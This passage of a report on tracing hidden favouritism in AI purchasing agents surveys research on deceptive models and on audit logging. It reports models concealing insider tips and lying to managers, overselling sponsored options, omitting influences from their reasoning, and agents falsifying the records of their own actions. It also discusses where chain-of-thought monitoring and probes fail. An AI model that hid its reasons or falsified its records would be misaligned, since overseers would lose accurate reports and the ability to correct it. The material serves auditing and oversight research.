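
An agent may also leave out the real reason even when it could give it. The flight-booking assistants that Wu and colleagues tested often didn't mention that a flight was sponsored, and some oversold it. Grok 4.1 described the sponsored flight in disproportionately positive terms 96% of the time. A manager who checked only for lies would miss a flattering but true remark about X's deliveries.

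### The trader that hid its tip

In the best-known experiment on this kind of concealment, from 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an investment manager at a fictional firm. GPT-4 received a tip about an unannounced merger, traded on it, and kept the tip out of its report to its manager, although nobody had told it to lie.

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same scenario on seven open-weight models, varying the instructions and the pressure on the firm. The models traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs, and 90.8% of the reports on those trades hid or misrepresented the tip's role. When the manager then asked directly whether the model had known about the merger, the model kept up the deception in 96.5% of the runs with a deceptive report. Overall, 31.0% of runs included a trade on the tip, a deceptive report and a false answer to the manager.

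That figure doubled to 62.2% when three agents shared the work, with one gathering information, one recommending a strategy and one deciding. Most of the increase came from more frequent trading on the tip, since single agents already lied nearly every time they traded on it. A purchasing agent that relies on other agents for quotes and advice has a similar structure, though these tests don't show that it would behave the same way.

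In one run, Llama-3.1-70B reasoned privately that it had used inside information and needed a deceptive reply. It then told the manager that its algorithms had spotted strong potential in the company. Anyone who could read the reasoning would have caught the lie. All seven models are smaller or older than today's leading ones. Training can also reduce the behaviour. When Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved trading, the rate fell from 31% to 16%. It fell to 6% after a second stage, in which a model already trained for honesty guided each model's own answers.

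Shkolnikov objects that Scheurer's experiment doesn't show that a model has a deceptive aim of its own, because the experimenters supplied the role, the goal and the pressure. This is a fair objection to claims about models' own aims, but it matters less to the manufacturer, because whoever arranged the favouritism may also have supplied the agent's aim. In Shkolnikov's own version of the scenario, giving the models a goal and a reason to hide the tip had much less effect than also telling them how to hide it, which raised their preference for concealment by a further 48 percentage points in one model and 24 in the other. If the purchasing agent keeps giving the same cover story about X, the investigator should check whether somebody wrote it into the instructions.

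Shkolnikov also varied whether the manager already knew about the tip. When she didn't, the models leaned further towards concealment, by 33 points in one model and 13 in the other, although the size of the effect depended heavily on how he worded the question. The manufacturer could similarly tell the agent that it already knows about the commission and see whether the agent's answer changes.

An admission obtained this way would still need checking, because models can confess to things they haven't done. Sheshadri and colleagues, who built the 56 models with hidden behaviours described earlier, tried adjusting the models' internal activity to make them more honest. The models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the AI investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3% as it followed false leads. But many of the models had confessed readily when asked, before the researchers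 trained them not to. Asking takes almost no effort, and an admission is valuable if it leads to a contract or a payment, however the manufacturer got it.

### How often does the reasoning mention a planted influence?

A chain of thought should be better evidence than a later explanation, because the model writes it before placing the order and can use it to decide. Researchers call such text faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect what they are looking for.

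Researchers usually test the faithfulness of a model's reasoning by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39%.

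The same researchers also looked at models whose training rewarded them for exploiting hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that those models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. This is worrying for the manufacturer, because a developer could similarly reward a model for choosing suppliers that pay, and the model might learn to choose X without ever writing down why.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Models acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low rates of 2025 don't hold for every model. Training method predicted the rate better than model size did.

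Young's keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. The rates depend on the counting method, but three methods applied to the same cases differed by at most 12.9 points, far less than this gap. A manufacturer that sees only the agent's closing message would miss most of the acknowledgements.

### When does a model have to write its reasons down?

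One explanation for the missing hints is that the models didn't need to reason in writing. If a model can answer a question immediately, the text that follows may only justify an answer it has already reached. On this view, reasoning text becomes reliable once a task is too hard to do without it.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested that view with four models on tasks that included a difficult medical diagnosis. They changed one fact about a patient at a time and measured how often the model still gave the right diagnosis. They counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model gave that diagnosis less than 1% of the time without it. Even then, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and the reasoning almost never mentioned its influence. This shows that a fact can influence a model's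 answer without appearing in the written reasoning, even when the model needs that reasoning to reach the answer. It isn't evidence of deceit, because the model may have been right to consider the patient's sex.

Their measure also works for suppliers. Let p₁ be the share of runs in which the agent chooses X when the influence is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent. At least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

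of the orders to X in the first group must then be due to the influence. If the reasoning mentions the influence in a share m of those orders, the monitorability score is m/R, up to a maximum of 1.

For example, suppose the agent chooses X in 80 of 100 runs when its instructions call X a partner, and in 50 of 100 when they don't. R is the 30 extra orders divided by 80, or 37.5%. If the reasoning mentions the partnership in 6 of the 80 orders, m is 7.5% and the score is 0.2, which means the reasoning mentions the partnership at only a fifth of the minimum rate it should. As with the swap test, the calculation can't identify which orders the partnership decided.

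A choice between two quotes would almost never meet the 1% condition, because an agent would pick X about half the time even without reasoning. Reasoning about a simple purchase is therefore especially likely to be a justification written after the choice.

More elaborate favouritism may be easier to detect in an agent's reasoning. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become monitorable when a model has to devote many consecutive steps to the matter in question. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a related result from the MonitorBench test, in which a planted cue was harder to detect when it mainly affected the final answer than when an extra condition shaped the reasoning leading to it. An agent writing specifications that only X can meet may have to work out in writing how to exclude X's rivals, which it would not need to do if it merely leaned towards X's name.

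Whoever reads an agent's reasoning can also misjudge it. Li, Ma and colleagues had a jury of three OpenAI models grade other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Its grades for one model's analyses were right 42% of the time, while marking every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models' analyses, it marked only 4 of the 34 wrong ones as incorrect. Two people who graded the same material agreed with each other far more than the jury agreed with either. A purchasing manager who reads that X's parts fail less often has a similar problem, because the claim sounds reasonable and the manager can't tell whether it's true without the failure records.

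An agent's purpose may be harder to read from its reasoning in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

For the manufacturer, then, a line in the reasoning such as "X is a partner, so I should prefer it" is strong evidence, especially if the deployer's instructions contain matching words, but the absence of such a line proves little.

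### Looking for a concept inside the model

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. These carry information about the text and about what the model will write. Someone with the model's files can record them while the agent compares the two quotes.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one chosen concept in the activations. To test for favouritism, an investigator would collect runs in which the agent was following an instruction to favour a supplier and runs in which it wasn't, then train the probe to tell them apart. The probe learns a direction, which is a weighted combination of the activations that tends to be higher when the concept is present. The investigator then calculates that combination for the activations from the order to X.

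Li, Ma and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a model's reasoning contained certain steps, such as identifying a security flaw. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the reasoning text was in the model's context at the time, and a classifier given only that text did about as well, so the probes may have detected only what the model was reading. In the same way, a probe for X's name would succeed on every order for which X sent a quote.

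A stronger test is to change the activations and see whether the model's verdict changes. Li, Ma and colleagues held the direction for "identifies a flaw" at its average value, and the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Doing the same with each of five random directions changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but holding the flaw direction fixed removed the flaw from the model's reasoning significantly more often than the random changes did. The direction probably affects the verdict, but random interference also changes many verdicts, so an investigator who didn't test random directions would have overestimated the effect.

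Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require the investigator to name the concept in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it, with labels such as "paid promotion" or "delivery delays". If the paid-promotion feature were active while the agent read X's quote, the investigator would have a lead without having suspected X. But the label is the researchers' interpretation, and the same feature might be active in an honest agent that had noticed the promotion and was discounting it.

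A newer method looks for concepts the model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. They make a small change to the activations at one layer, calculate how it would alter the model's final layer at that point in the text and at later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts. In symbols, the average for layer ℓ is

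J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ],

where h_ℓ stands for the activations at that layer and h_final for those at the last. Multiplying the activations by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. The averaging matters because it picks out a general readiness to mention something, and not just the next word in one particular sentence.

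In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". In another, trained to exploit the biases of the programs that score its answers, it showed "reward" and "bias". If the lens showed "commission" while the purchasing agent compared quotes that mentioned no commission, that would be worth investigating. It wouldn't be proof, since a cautious agent might be considering whether X's price included a commission. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it finds only concepts that match a single token, the word or piece of a word that a model handles as one unit, so it could miss many suppliers' names.

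### Do these methods find hidden objectives?

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues used an auditing game to test whether investigators could find a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting biases in the programs that grade answers in training, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what it was hiding. Three could examine its internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed to find the objective.

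That result supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much looking inside the model helped. The successful teams could also search the training data, and since only one team had less access, skill or luck might explain its failure. A manufacturer that rents its purchasing agent is in much the same position as that team, though it has the advantage of already suspecting X.

Results were less encouraging on the larger set of models that Sheshadri and colleagues built. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools for inspecting internals raised the AI investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with ordinary conversation. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but there were exceptions. The investigator identified one model's bias against laws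 regulating AI in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which found features related to AI governance. Two tools that used only the model's inputs and outputs did better still, at 15 of 16.

Often the tools found a clue that the investigator failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. The autoencoder showed features for the format of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Similarly, an investigator could find a feature for "supplier discounts" but not know enough about purchasing to ask whose discounts they were.

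Real cases could be harder. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with a short, narrow round of extra training, which may leave clearer traces inside a model than a preference that developed gradually.

### From a concept to a $9,600 order

Even clearly detecting a representation of X's interests inside the model would not show that this representation caused the order. The model has to represent those interests whether it follows an instruction to favour X or notices the instruction and rejects it.

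An investigator with full access could test the link by replaying the order. They would run the same version of the model on the same text many times, first unmodified, then with the suspect direction suppressed, and then with random directions suppressed for comparison. Suppose X wins 90% of the unmodified runs, 55% with the suspect direction suppressed, and about 88% with random directions suppressed. The investigator could then say that this part of the model's computation favours X in this situation. The replay requires an exact copy of what the agent read, saved at the time.

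The investigator might also find nothing. Li, Ma and colleagues studied a case in which a hint from an authority clearly changed a model's answers, but they found no compact mechanism for the effect in seven different analyses. The computation may have been spread too widely through the model for their methods to isolate. A deployer shouldn't be able to clear its agent just by reporting that its engineers examined the agent's internals and found no preference for X.

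Chance can also produce an order that the model didn't favour. Models usually choose each word at random, with probabilities set by the scores they give the candidates. Shkolnikov found false answers even where the model had scored the true answer higher. If the purchasing agent gives the rival an 80% chance and X 20%, it will buy from X one time in five even though it favours the rival. This would be visible in the scores, but not in the order or the explanation that follows it.

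These measurements don't show whether anyone arranged a preference for X, or who did, so the investigator would still need the instructions, training records and payment records.

Few people can make these measurements. A manufacturer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can, if it can find someone with the skills. A manufacturer that rents an agent built on a closed model sees only the agent's answers and perhaps a summary of its reasoning. The deployer may have little more, because the developer keeps the model's files. A court would have to rely on the developer to run the tests or to give an outside expert access, and the developer may be the company under suspicion.

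## What must be recorded so that misuse can be traced?

Most of the evidence described so far exists only if someone saved it at the time. An investigator needs the text the agent read to replay the order to X, and earlier versions of the instructions to work out when a preference for X first appeared in them. Many systems save much less than this, and some don't even record that an agent was involved.

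### An order logged under the wrong name

Suppose the purchasing manager connects the agent to the ordering system through his own account. The system then logs the $9,600 order as if he had placed it himself. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, describes this as a common failure. With such a log, a manager who took X's money and placed the order by hand could blame the agent. If the deployer had told the agent to favour X, the log would implicate an innocent manager.

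South proposes a credential that identifies both the manager and the purchasing agent. Many services accept a JSON Web Token, a small signed file with facts about whoever is making a request. Its optional "act" field, short for actor, identifies the party acting for the user. The agent's token could list the manager as the person who gave the authority and "purchasing agent 07" as the software using it, and the ordering system could log both names.

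South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a fuller version with three tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies the manager. It is the same token that many websites already use for logins.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its model, abilities and known limitations.
- The delegation token links the other two. The manager signs it, and it sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether he has withdrawn it. It can also give the address of a log to which services report what the agent did.

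X's ordering system could check all three before accepting an order. The manager would find it hard to deny later that he had authorised the agent, a property called non-repudiation in security. Bucci and Lu warn that the record's value as evidence also depends on how an organisation creates, protects and keeps it. They add that a principal may withdraw a permission while the agent is using it, so the record needs precise times for both the withdrawal and the use.

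The tokens would show who authorised the agent but not whether it was loyal. The manager could add a purpose such as "buy on the best terms for the manufacturer", but X's computer couldn't check it. South and colleagues advise against relying on instructions in ordinary language for security, because a model may interpret them differently from the user. They prefer to enforce precise limits on which files, accounts and services the agent can use, but the order to X stays within all of those limits.

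### Which task was the agent doing?

An agent often works on several tasks at once, for different people. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, show that ordinary logs can't in general reveal which delegation an action belonged to, even if they correctly record which agent acted and everything it did.

In one example, an agent has two delegations that overlap in time. The agent uses Google Drive for files, Slack for messages and Confluence for shared notes. The log includes a trace identifier, which tracing software attaches to events that follow from the same request.

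| Event | What the agent did | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a file in Drive | A |
| 2 | Read messages in Slack | B |
| 3 | Read another file in Drive | A |
| 4 | Read a page in Confluence | B |
| 5 | Posted a message in Slack | B |
| 6 | Wrote a file in Drive | A |

Mishra and Sharad suggest two ways of assigning these events. One gives the first delegation everything in trace A, and the other gives it everything the agent did in Drive. In their example, the two assignments are the same, because events 1, 3 and 6 are both the whole of trace A and all the work in Drive. A small change to the example produces two different assignments that fit the same log, as they intended. Suppose the agent read the Drive files for the first delegation, lost its connection, and posted its findings in Slack after reconnecting, which put the post in a different trace. Event 5 then belongs to the first delegation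 too, but the log is unchanged. If each delegation has at least one event, there are 62 ways to divide six events between two delegations, and this log is consistent with all of them.

The difference could matter a lot to the manufacturer. Suppose the first delegation came from the purchasing manager and the second from an engineer, and in event 5 the rival's $9,400 quote was posted in a channel that X's salesman can read. The investigator would need to know whose task led to the leak, but couldn't tell from the log.

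The general proof is short. Let E be the set of events, R_causal the links between events that caused one another, and attr the details of each event, such as its time and the tool used. Let R_auth be the true assignment of events to delegations. An ordinary log is then a function

F(E, R_causal, attr, R_auth) = (E, R_causal, attr),

which discards R_auth. Any two assignments therefore produce the same log, so nobody can recover the true one from the log alone.

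The result may seem trivial, because it assumes that the log has no field for the delegation and concludes that the delegation is missing. An obvious response is to add the field. Mishra and Sharad agree that it is necessary, but argue that a bare identifier isn't enough. Someone has to control who can issue identifiers, or a compromised program could attribute its actions to an innocent person's task. A blank field is also ambiguous, because it could mean either that nobody delegated the action or that the record is incomplete. They set four requirements for a log:

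- Every event carries a lasting identifier for the delegation under which the agent acted.
- The log stores authority separately from cause and effect, because one delegation can cover several traces and one trace can include several delegations.
- When an agent passes authority to another agent, the log links the new delegation to the original, so that a search for the original finds both.
- Different systems describe actions and resources in the same terms, such as "read", "write", "share" and "invoke".

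To meet these requirements, Mishra and Sharad put a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway adds the delegation identifier to each event as it happens, or marks the event "unknown" if there is no identifier. It treats labels supplied by the agent as untrusted.

Mishra and Sharad compared this with the usual ways of grouping events, using simulated work by 100,000 agents. Grouping by trace typically found only 6% of a delegation's events in a workflow with parallel subtasks, and 4% in one with many retries. Grouping events that happened close together typically found all of them, but could also include events from other tasks. The gateway necessarily found every event that passed through it, because it had labelled them. The experiment therefore measures how badly the alternatives can fail under conditions chosen to be difficult. A company whose agent handles one order at a time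 may have little trouble with an ordinary log.

### Attribution doesn't reveal intent

Mishra and Sharad stress that their method attributes actions to delegations and doesn't infer why the agent took them. If a hidden instruction on X's website leads the agent to order from X, the gateway attributes the order to the purchasing manager's delegation. This attribution is correct because the agent used his authority, but it doesn't prove that he wanted the order.

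The gateway can still flag some suspicious behaviour. In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise the last quarter's sales. The agent reads the sales figures, then a table of employees' pay, and then shares a detailed breakdown in a Slack channel with many members. A program can detect that the agent has started to use a new type of resource, or to share information for the first time, without new approval. It doesn't need to read the documents to do this.

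Such a program would ignore the order placed with X, because the agent places orders with approved suppliers every day. The only unusual feature is that the agent passed over a cheaper quote. The gateway deliberately doesn't record the content of documents and messages, which protects privacy but also means that it records neither price.

### What would the record of the order have to contain?

A record that could expose an undisclosed beneficiary must include much more than the action and the delegation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to build logs that include an agent's inputs, its tool calls, the plans it rejected and the influence of information it retrieved. All of these would help the manufacturer, although influence is hard to record. A log can store a web page the agent read, but the agent's written reasoning may not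 mention how the page affected its choice.

The instructions and the model version matter because either can change between orders. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) considers how to check a company's claim that the agent it runs is the one it documented. The record of each run should identify the model, the tools and the controls in force, such as approval rules, so that an auditor can compare them with the documentation. According to the paper, a draft NIST standard covers documentation of datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work. A deployer could therefore document its model thoroughly and leave out the instruction that favours partner suppliers.

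Someone should also be answerable for each standing instruction. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls for a named person to answer for every consequential decision, including the instructions that agents carry out, and for a record to be made before anyone acts on the decision. The paper is mainly about leading AI laboratories, but the same practice could be used for a purchasing agent. An instruction to prefer "strategic suppliers" would be recorded with the name of the person who approved it, the evidence for it and any objections. The paper adds that such a record makes people answerable but doesn't by itself hold them accountable, because accountability also requires that their explanations can lead to consequences.

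If the agent gives part of its work to another agent, the record has to cover that work too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what to log at each handover, including the identities of both agents, the task, the permissions used, the time, the outcome and a link to the task that led to it. These fields would show that the purchasing agent asked another company's search agent for quotes and that the task was marked as completed, but not that the search agent had left out the cheaper quote. The record should therefore also include what the search agent found and what it returned.

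The table below is a complete record for the order to X, in the version of the example where the deployer receives the commission.

| Field | Entry for the order to X | Would it reveal the commission? |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | From the purchasing manager to purchasing agent 07: buy the part from an approved supplier for up to $10,000, on the best terms for the manufacturer | No |
| Action | Ordered the part from X for $9,600, with the time and order number | No |
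| Model and tools | Exact versions and settings | No, but an investigator needs them to replay the decision |
| Instructions | Full system prompt, including "prefer partner suppliers", with the date and the name of the deployer's employee who added it | Partly, because it shows the preference but not the payment |
| Search results | Both quotes, with the order in which the search tool ranked them and the rule it used | Partly, if the rule mentions partners |
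| Options rejected | The rival's equal part at $9,400, with the same delivery date | No, but it shows that the agent paid $200 too much |
| Outside content | Saved copies of the quotes and web pages the agent read | No, but it would reveal a hidden instruction if there were one |
| Stated reason | X delivers reliably | No |
| Commercial relationships | X pays the deployer 2% of each order | Yes, if the deployer declares it |
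| Onward delegation | A search agent run by another company, with its permissions and results | No, but it identifies another company to question |
| Human approval | None, because the order was below $10,000 | No |

Only the field for commercial relationships directly reveals the commission, and the deployer, which has to fill it in, has the most reason to hide it. The field is still useful if nobody can leave it blank, because a deployer that writes "none" makes a false statement about a specific order, which is much easier to challenge than silence. The manufacturer could also require X to declare on each quote whether it pays anyone in connection with the sale. To hide the commission, the deployer and X would then both have to lie, and each would risk the other telling the truth.

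If X pays someone other than the deployer, the deployer can truthfully declare that it receives nothing. The history of instructions is then the best evidence against a corrupt purchasing manager, and the saved web pages are the best evidence of planted text. If the model had a secret loyalty, the record of a single order would contain almost no evidence of it except the version of the model that placed the order.

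The rejected quotes are much more informative across many orders. With 1,000 complete records, the manufacturer could count how often the agent chose X when another supplier offered an equal part for less, and how often it did the same for every other supplier. This would be less reliable than a swap test, since real quotes differ in many ways, but it uses decisions the agent has already made and can't have adjusted for a test. To catch a search tool that hides quotes, the deployer would have to record the tool's results before it ranks them, or the manufacturer could ask rival suppliers for copies of the quotes they sent.

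### Who writes the log?

If an agent writes its own log, whatever corrupted its decision could also corrupt the record of it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating falsified parts of the records of their actions.

In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the system around the agent writes each record instead, before the action runs, and the action can't run without one. The record includes the principal, the limits of the permission, the version of the rules and the decision to allow the action. *Bounded Agents* claims that this makes the log complete, but that is true only of actions that go through the system, so an agent that found another way to send an order could act without leaving a record. The proposal also doesn't aim to stop harmful actions that the agent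 has permission to take, such as the order to X.

*Right to History* (2026) found nothing comparable in many of the tools that developers use to build agents. One had no audit log, and another could pause for a person's approval but kept no verifiable record of doing so. The paper concludes that developers have built ways to set rules for agents but not ways to prove later what the agents did.

Companies that monitor their agents for faults may still lack such records. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes monitoring from auditability, which requires records good enough to establish what happened, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. Even an auditable record might make the order to X look proper, because the order complied with every written rule. An auditor would notice a problem only if the policy also required the agent to justify paying more than the lowest equivalent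 quote.

### How can anyone tell if the log has changed?

The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different string. The hash of each record also covers the hash of the one before it:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁).

If the deployer later changes the rival's price in record 50 from $9,400 to $9,700 to make X look cheaper, the record's hash no longer matches its contents. Recomputing the hash breaks the link to record 51, and repairing each link breaks the next one, up to the last record.

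A deployer that controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes, so someone else has to hold a recent hash. If the deployer sends the manufacturer the latest hash every evening, it can't rewrite an earlier day without producing a hash that differs from the manufacturer's copy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes stronger versions that publish hashes in a public log or on a ledger shared by several companies. With a shared ledger, no single company controls the evidence, but someone still has to work out which entries belong to the same task.

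*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* advises companies not to call such a log "tamper-proof", since the method only makes changes detectable. The method also doesn't reveal events that nobody logged. To test for missing events, an auditor has to compare the log, in both directions, with a second record that the agent doesn't write. For orders, the second record could be the manufacturer's bank statements, because every real order should lead to a payment and every payment should match an order. There may be no second record of the text the agent read, so an auditor would be less likely to notice if a deployer omitted a web page than if it omitted an order.

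A hash chain also does not show whether a record was true when it was written. If the deployer falsely enters "none" under commercial relationships on the day of the order, the chain will prove only that the entry has not changed since.

### Who keeps it, and for how long?

Each company involved in a purchase keeps part of the evidence. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task.

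Luitel proposes attaching a reference number to every request in a task and recording it in each company's log. The agent provider would sign a statement linking the number to the user, the agent and the limits the user approved. The retailer would check the purchase against those limits before accepting it, so the user in the example would not have been charged. In the manufacturer's case, the reference would connect the manager's instruction, the agent's decision and X's invoice. It wouldn't connect them to the $192 commission, because X pays that separately and has no reason to put the reference on the payment.

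Neither the deployer nor the purchasing manager should have the only copy of the log, because either might have something to hide. The manufacturer could receive a copy of each record as the agent works and store it where its purchasing staff can read but not delete it. The manufacturer would then still have the evidence if it changed deployers or the deployer went out of business.

A complete log also creates risks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that it may contain the whole task, the agent's reasoning, personal data and details of its credentials, which makes it a valuable target for thieves. The manufacturer's log would also contain every supplier's prices, and a deployer that works with X could use these to tell X how low its next quote has to be. The manufacturer could reduce this risk by encrypting the prices and keeping the key, or by storing the documents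 itself and leaving the deployer with only their hashes, which would still show whether anyone had altered a document.

Luitel's reference number raises a smaller privacy problem, because even a random number can help companies track someone's activity across services. He therefore recommends that it expire quickly and be visible only to the companies involved in the task. An investigator would still need to find the number in each company's archive later, so it should stop working for new requests but stay in old records.

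How long to keep the log depends on how long misuse can go unnoticed. A single $200 overpayment probably won't attract attention, and a pattern of them might take a year to appear. In England, a company usually has six years to sue for breach of contract, so deleting the records after six months could destroy the evidence long before the claim expires. The company may have to delete personal data sooner, but it can usually keep the prices, instructions and model versions.

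The records need little storage. Mishra and Sharad's gateway added 247 bytes to each event, for a total of 588 bytes. If the purchasing agent generated 500 events per order, 1,000 orders would take up less than 300 megabytes. Saved web pages and documents would need more space, but storing them would still cost little compared with the $200,000 that the manufacturer would lose if it overpaid on all 1,000 orders. The gateway usually delayed each action by less than a third of a millisecond, although Mishra and Sharad expect the overhead to rise in large deployments. *Auditable Agents* similarly reports a delay of a few milliseconds for checking and recording each action before it runs.

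Most of the expense will probably be staff time. Mishra and Sharad estimate that answering a typical question about a delegation took 6 to 14 steps of matching and combining ordinary logs, but only 1 to 3 steps with their logs. They didn't measure how long it takes someone to notice that a $9,400 quote should have won.

### What do laws and standards require?

The EU AI Act has the most developed logging rules, but they apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records should help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires providers (roughly what this report calls developers) to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period.

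These duties don't apply yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. Buying parts isn't a listed area, so the rules would probably never apply to the manufacturer's agent. Even if they did, Article 12 doesn't specifically require a log of rejected quotes or commissions.

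The AI AGENT Act, the US Senate bill described earlier, has a simpler rule. According to a summary from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), the June draft would require an agent to keep real-time records of what it does for a user and give them to the user, unless the user has told it to delete them. The agent also couldn't pass on its authority without the user's express, specific and revocable consent. Davis Wright Tremaine says users couldn't waive the bill's fiduciary-style duties. If those duties include record-keeping, a deployer couldn't remove that duty through its terms of service.

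A record of actions would include the order to X but not necessarily the $9,400 quote, because ignoring a quote isn't obviously an action. The deletion exception protects privacy but creates another weakness, since a hidden instruction on a web page could try to convince the agent that its user wanted the records deleted. Luitel adds that the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence connecting the records of different companies. The NIST standards the bill calls for would also cover auditable records.

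NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks what information an agent's identity should include and whether that identity should last only as long as a task. The project would look at ways to trace an action to a particular agent and then to the person who gave it authority, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST published the paper on 5 February and invited comments until 2 April, including on auditing and non-repudiation. It has since released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to the project's page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

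Luitel points out that NIST's initial work covers agents inside an organisation but leaves out those from untrusted outside sources. The manufacturer's own agent fits that scope well, but another company's search agent might not. NIST's work also creates no legal duty.

A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, goes further on log integrity. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* quotes the draft's requirement that audit records be tamper-evident and its aim of letting investigators reconstruct both what an agent did and what authority it had. This draft is also voluntary for companies.

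| Rule or standard | Who would have to keep records | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Law, but the duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI AGENT Act | Agents that act for users of large online platforms | Bill, introduced in July 2026 |
| NIST's work on agent identity | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Concept paper from February 2026 |
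| Internet Engineering Task Force draft | Companies that adopt it | Draft |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | Companies that adopt it | Published protocol |

Of these, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) comes closest to recording a single purchase. Luitel explains that it can record the limits a user approved and the information each company received, for use in a dispute. AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long each company must keep its evidence or how anyone can retrieve it.

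AP2 would help the user whose agent bought an unwanted shirt, because the record would show that the purchase broke the user's instruction. It could hurt the manufacturer, because the record would show that the manufacturer had approved purchases of up to $10,000 from approved suppliers and that X had received a valid order for $9,600. X and the deployer could use that record to defend the purchase, and the manufacturer would need the rejected quote and the deployer's instructions to answer them.

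## What oversight can bring an undisclosed beneficiary to light?

A record of the order to X is useful only if the person who reads it has nothing to lose by finding the commission. The purchasing manager is the obvious person to read it, but if X pays him the $192, he will approve the order and say nothing. Banks and public auditors have long had this problem with human staff, and much of what they learned also applies to an AI purchasing agent.

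### Splitting the job between people

In the early 1990s Nick Leeson traded for Barings Bank in Singapore and also ran the office that settled and recorded his trades. He hid his losses in an error account until February 1995. The losses came to £827 million, and the bank collapsed.

Auditors guard against this with separation of duties, so that no one person controls a whole transaction. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, tells agencies to have different people authorise, record and review transactions. At the manufacturer, one employee could write the agent's instructions, another could approve suppliers and a third could review orders. If X pays the first to add a rule in its favour, the reviewer gets none of the money and can ask why orders to X have doubled. X could also bribe the reviewer, but that would cost more and involve another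 person who might reveal the scheme.

A small firm may not have three people to spare, and a shared administrator account would undo the separation of duties. Dividing the work among AI agents instead of people is a weaker substitute. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe FedEx's plan for separate manager, audit and worker agents. If one person configures all the agents, that person can tell the worker agent to prefer X and the audit agent to ignore it.

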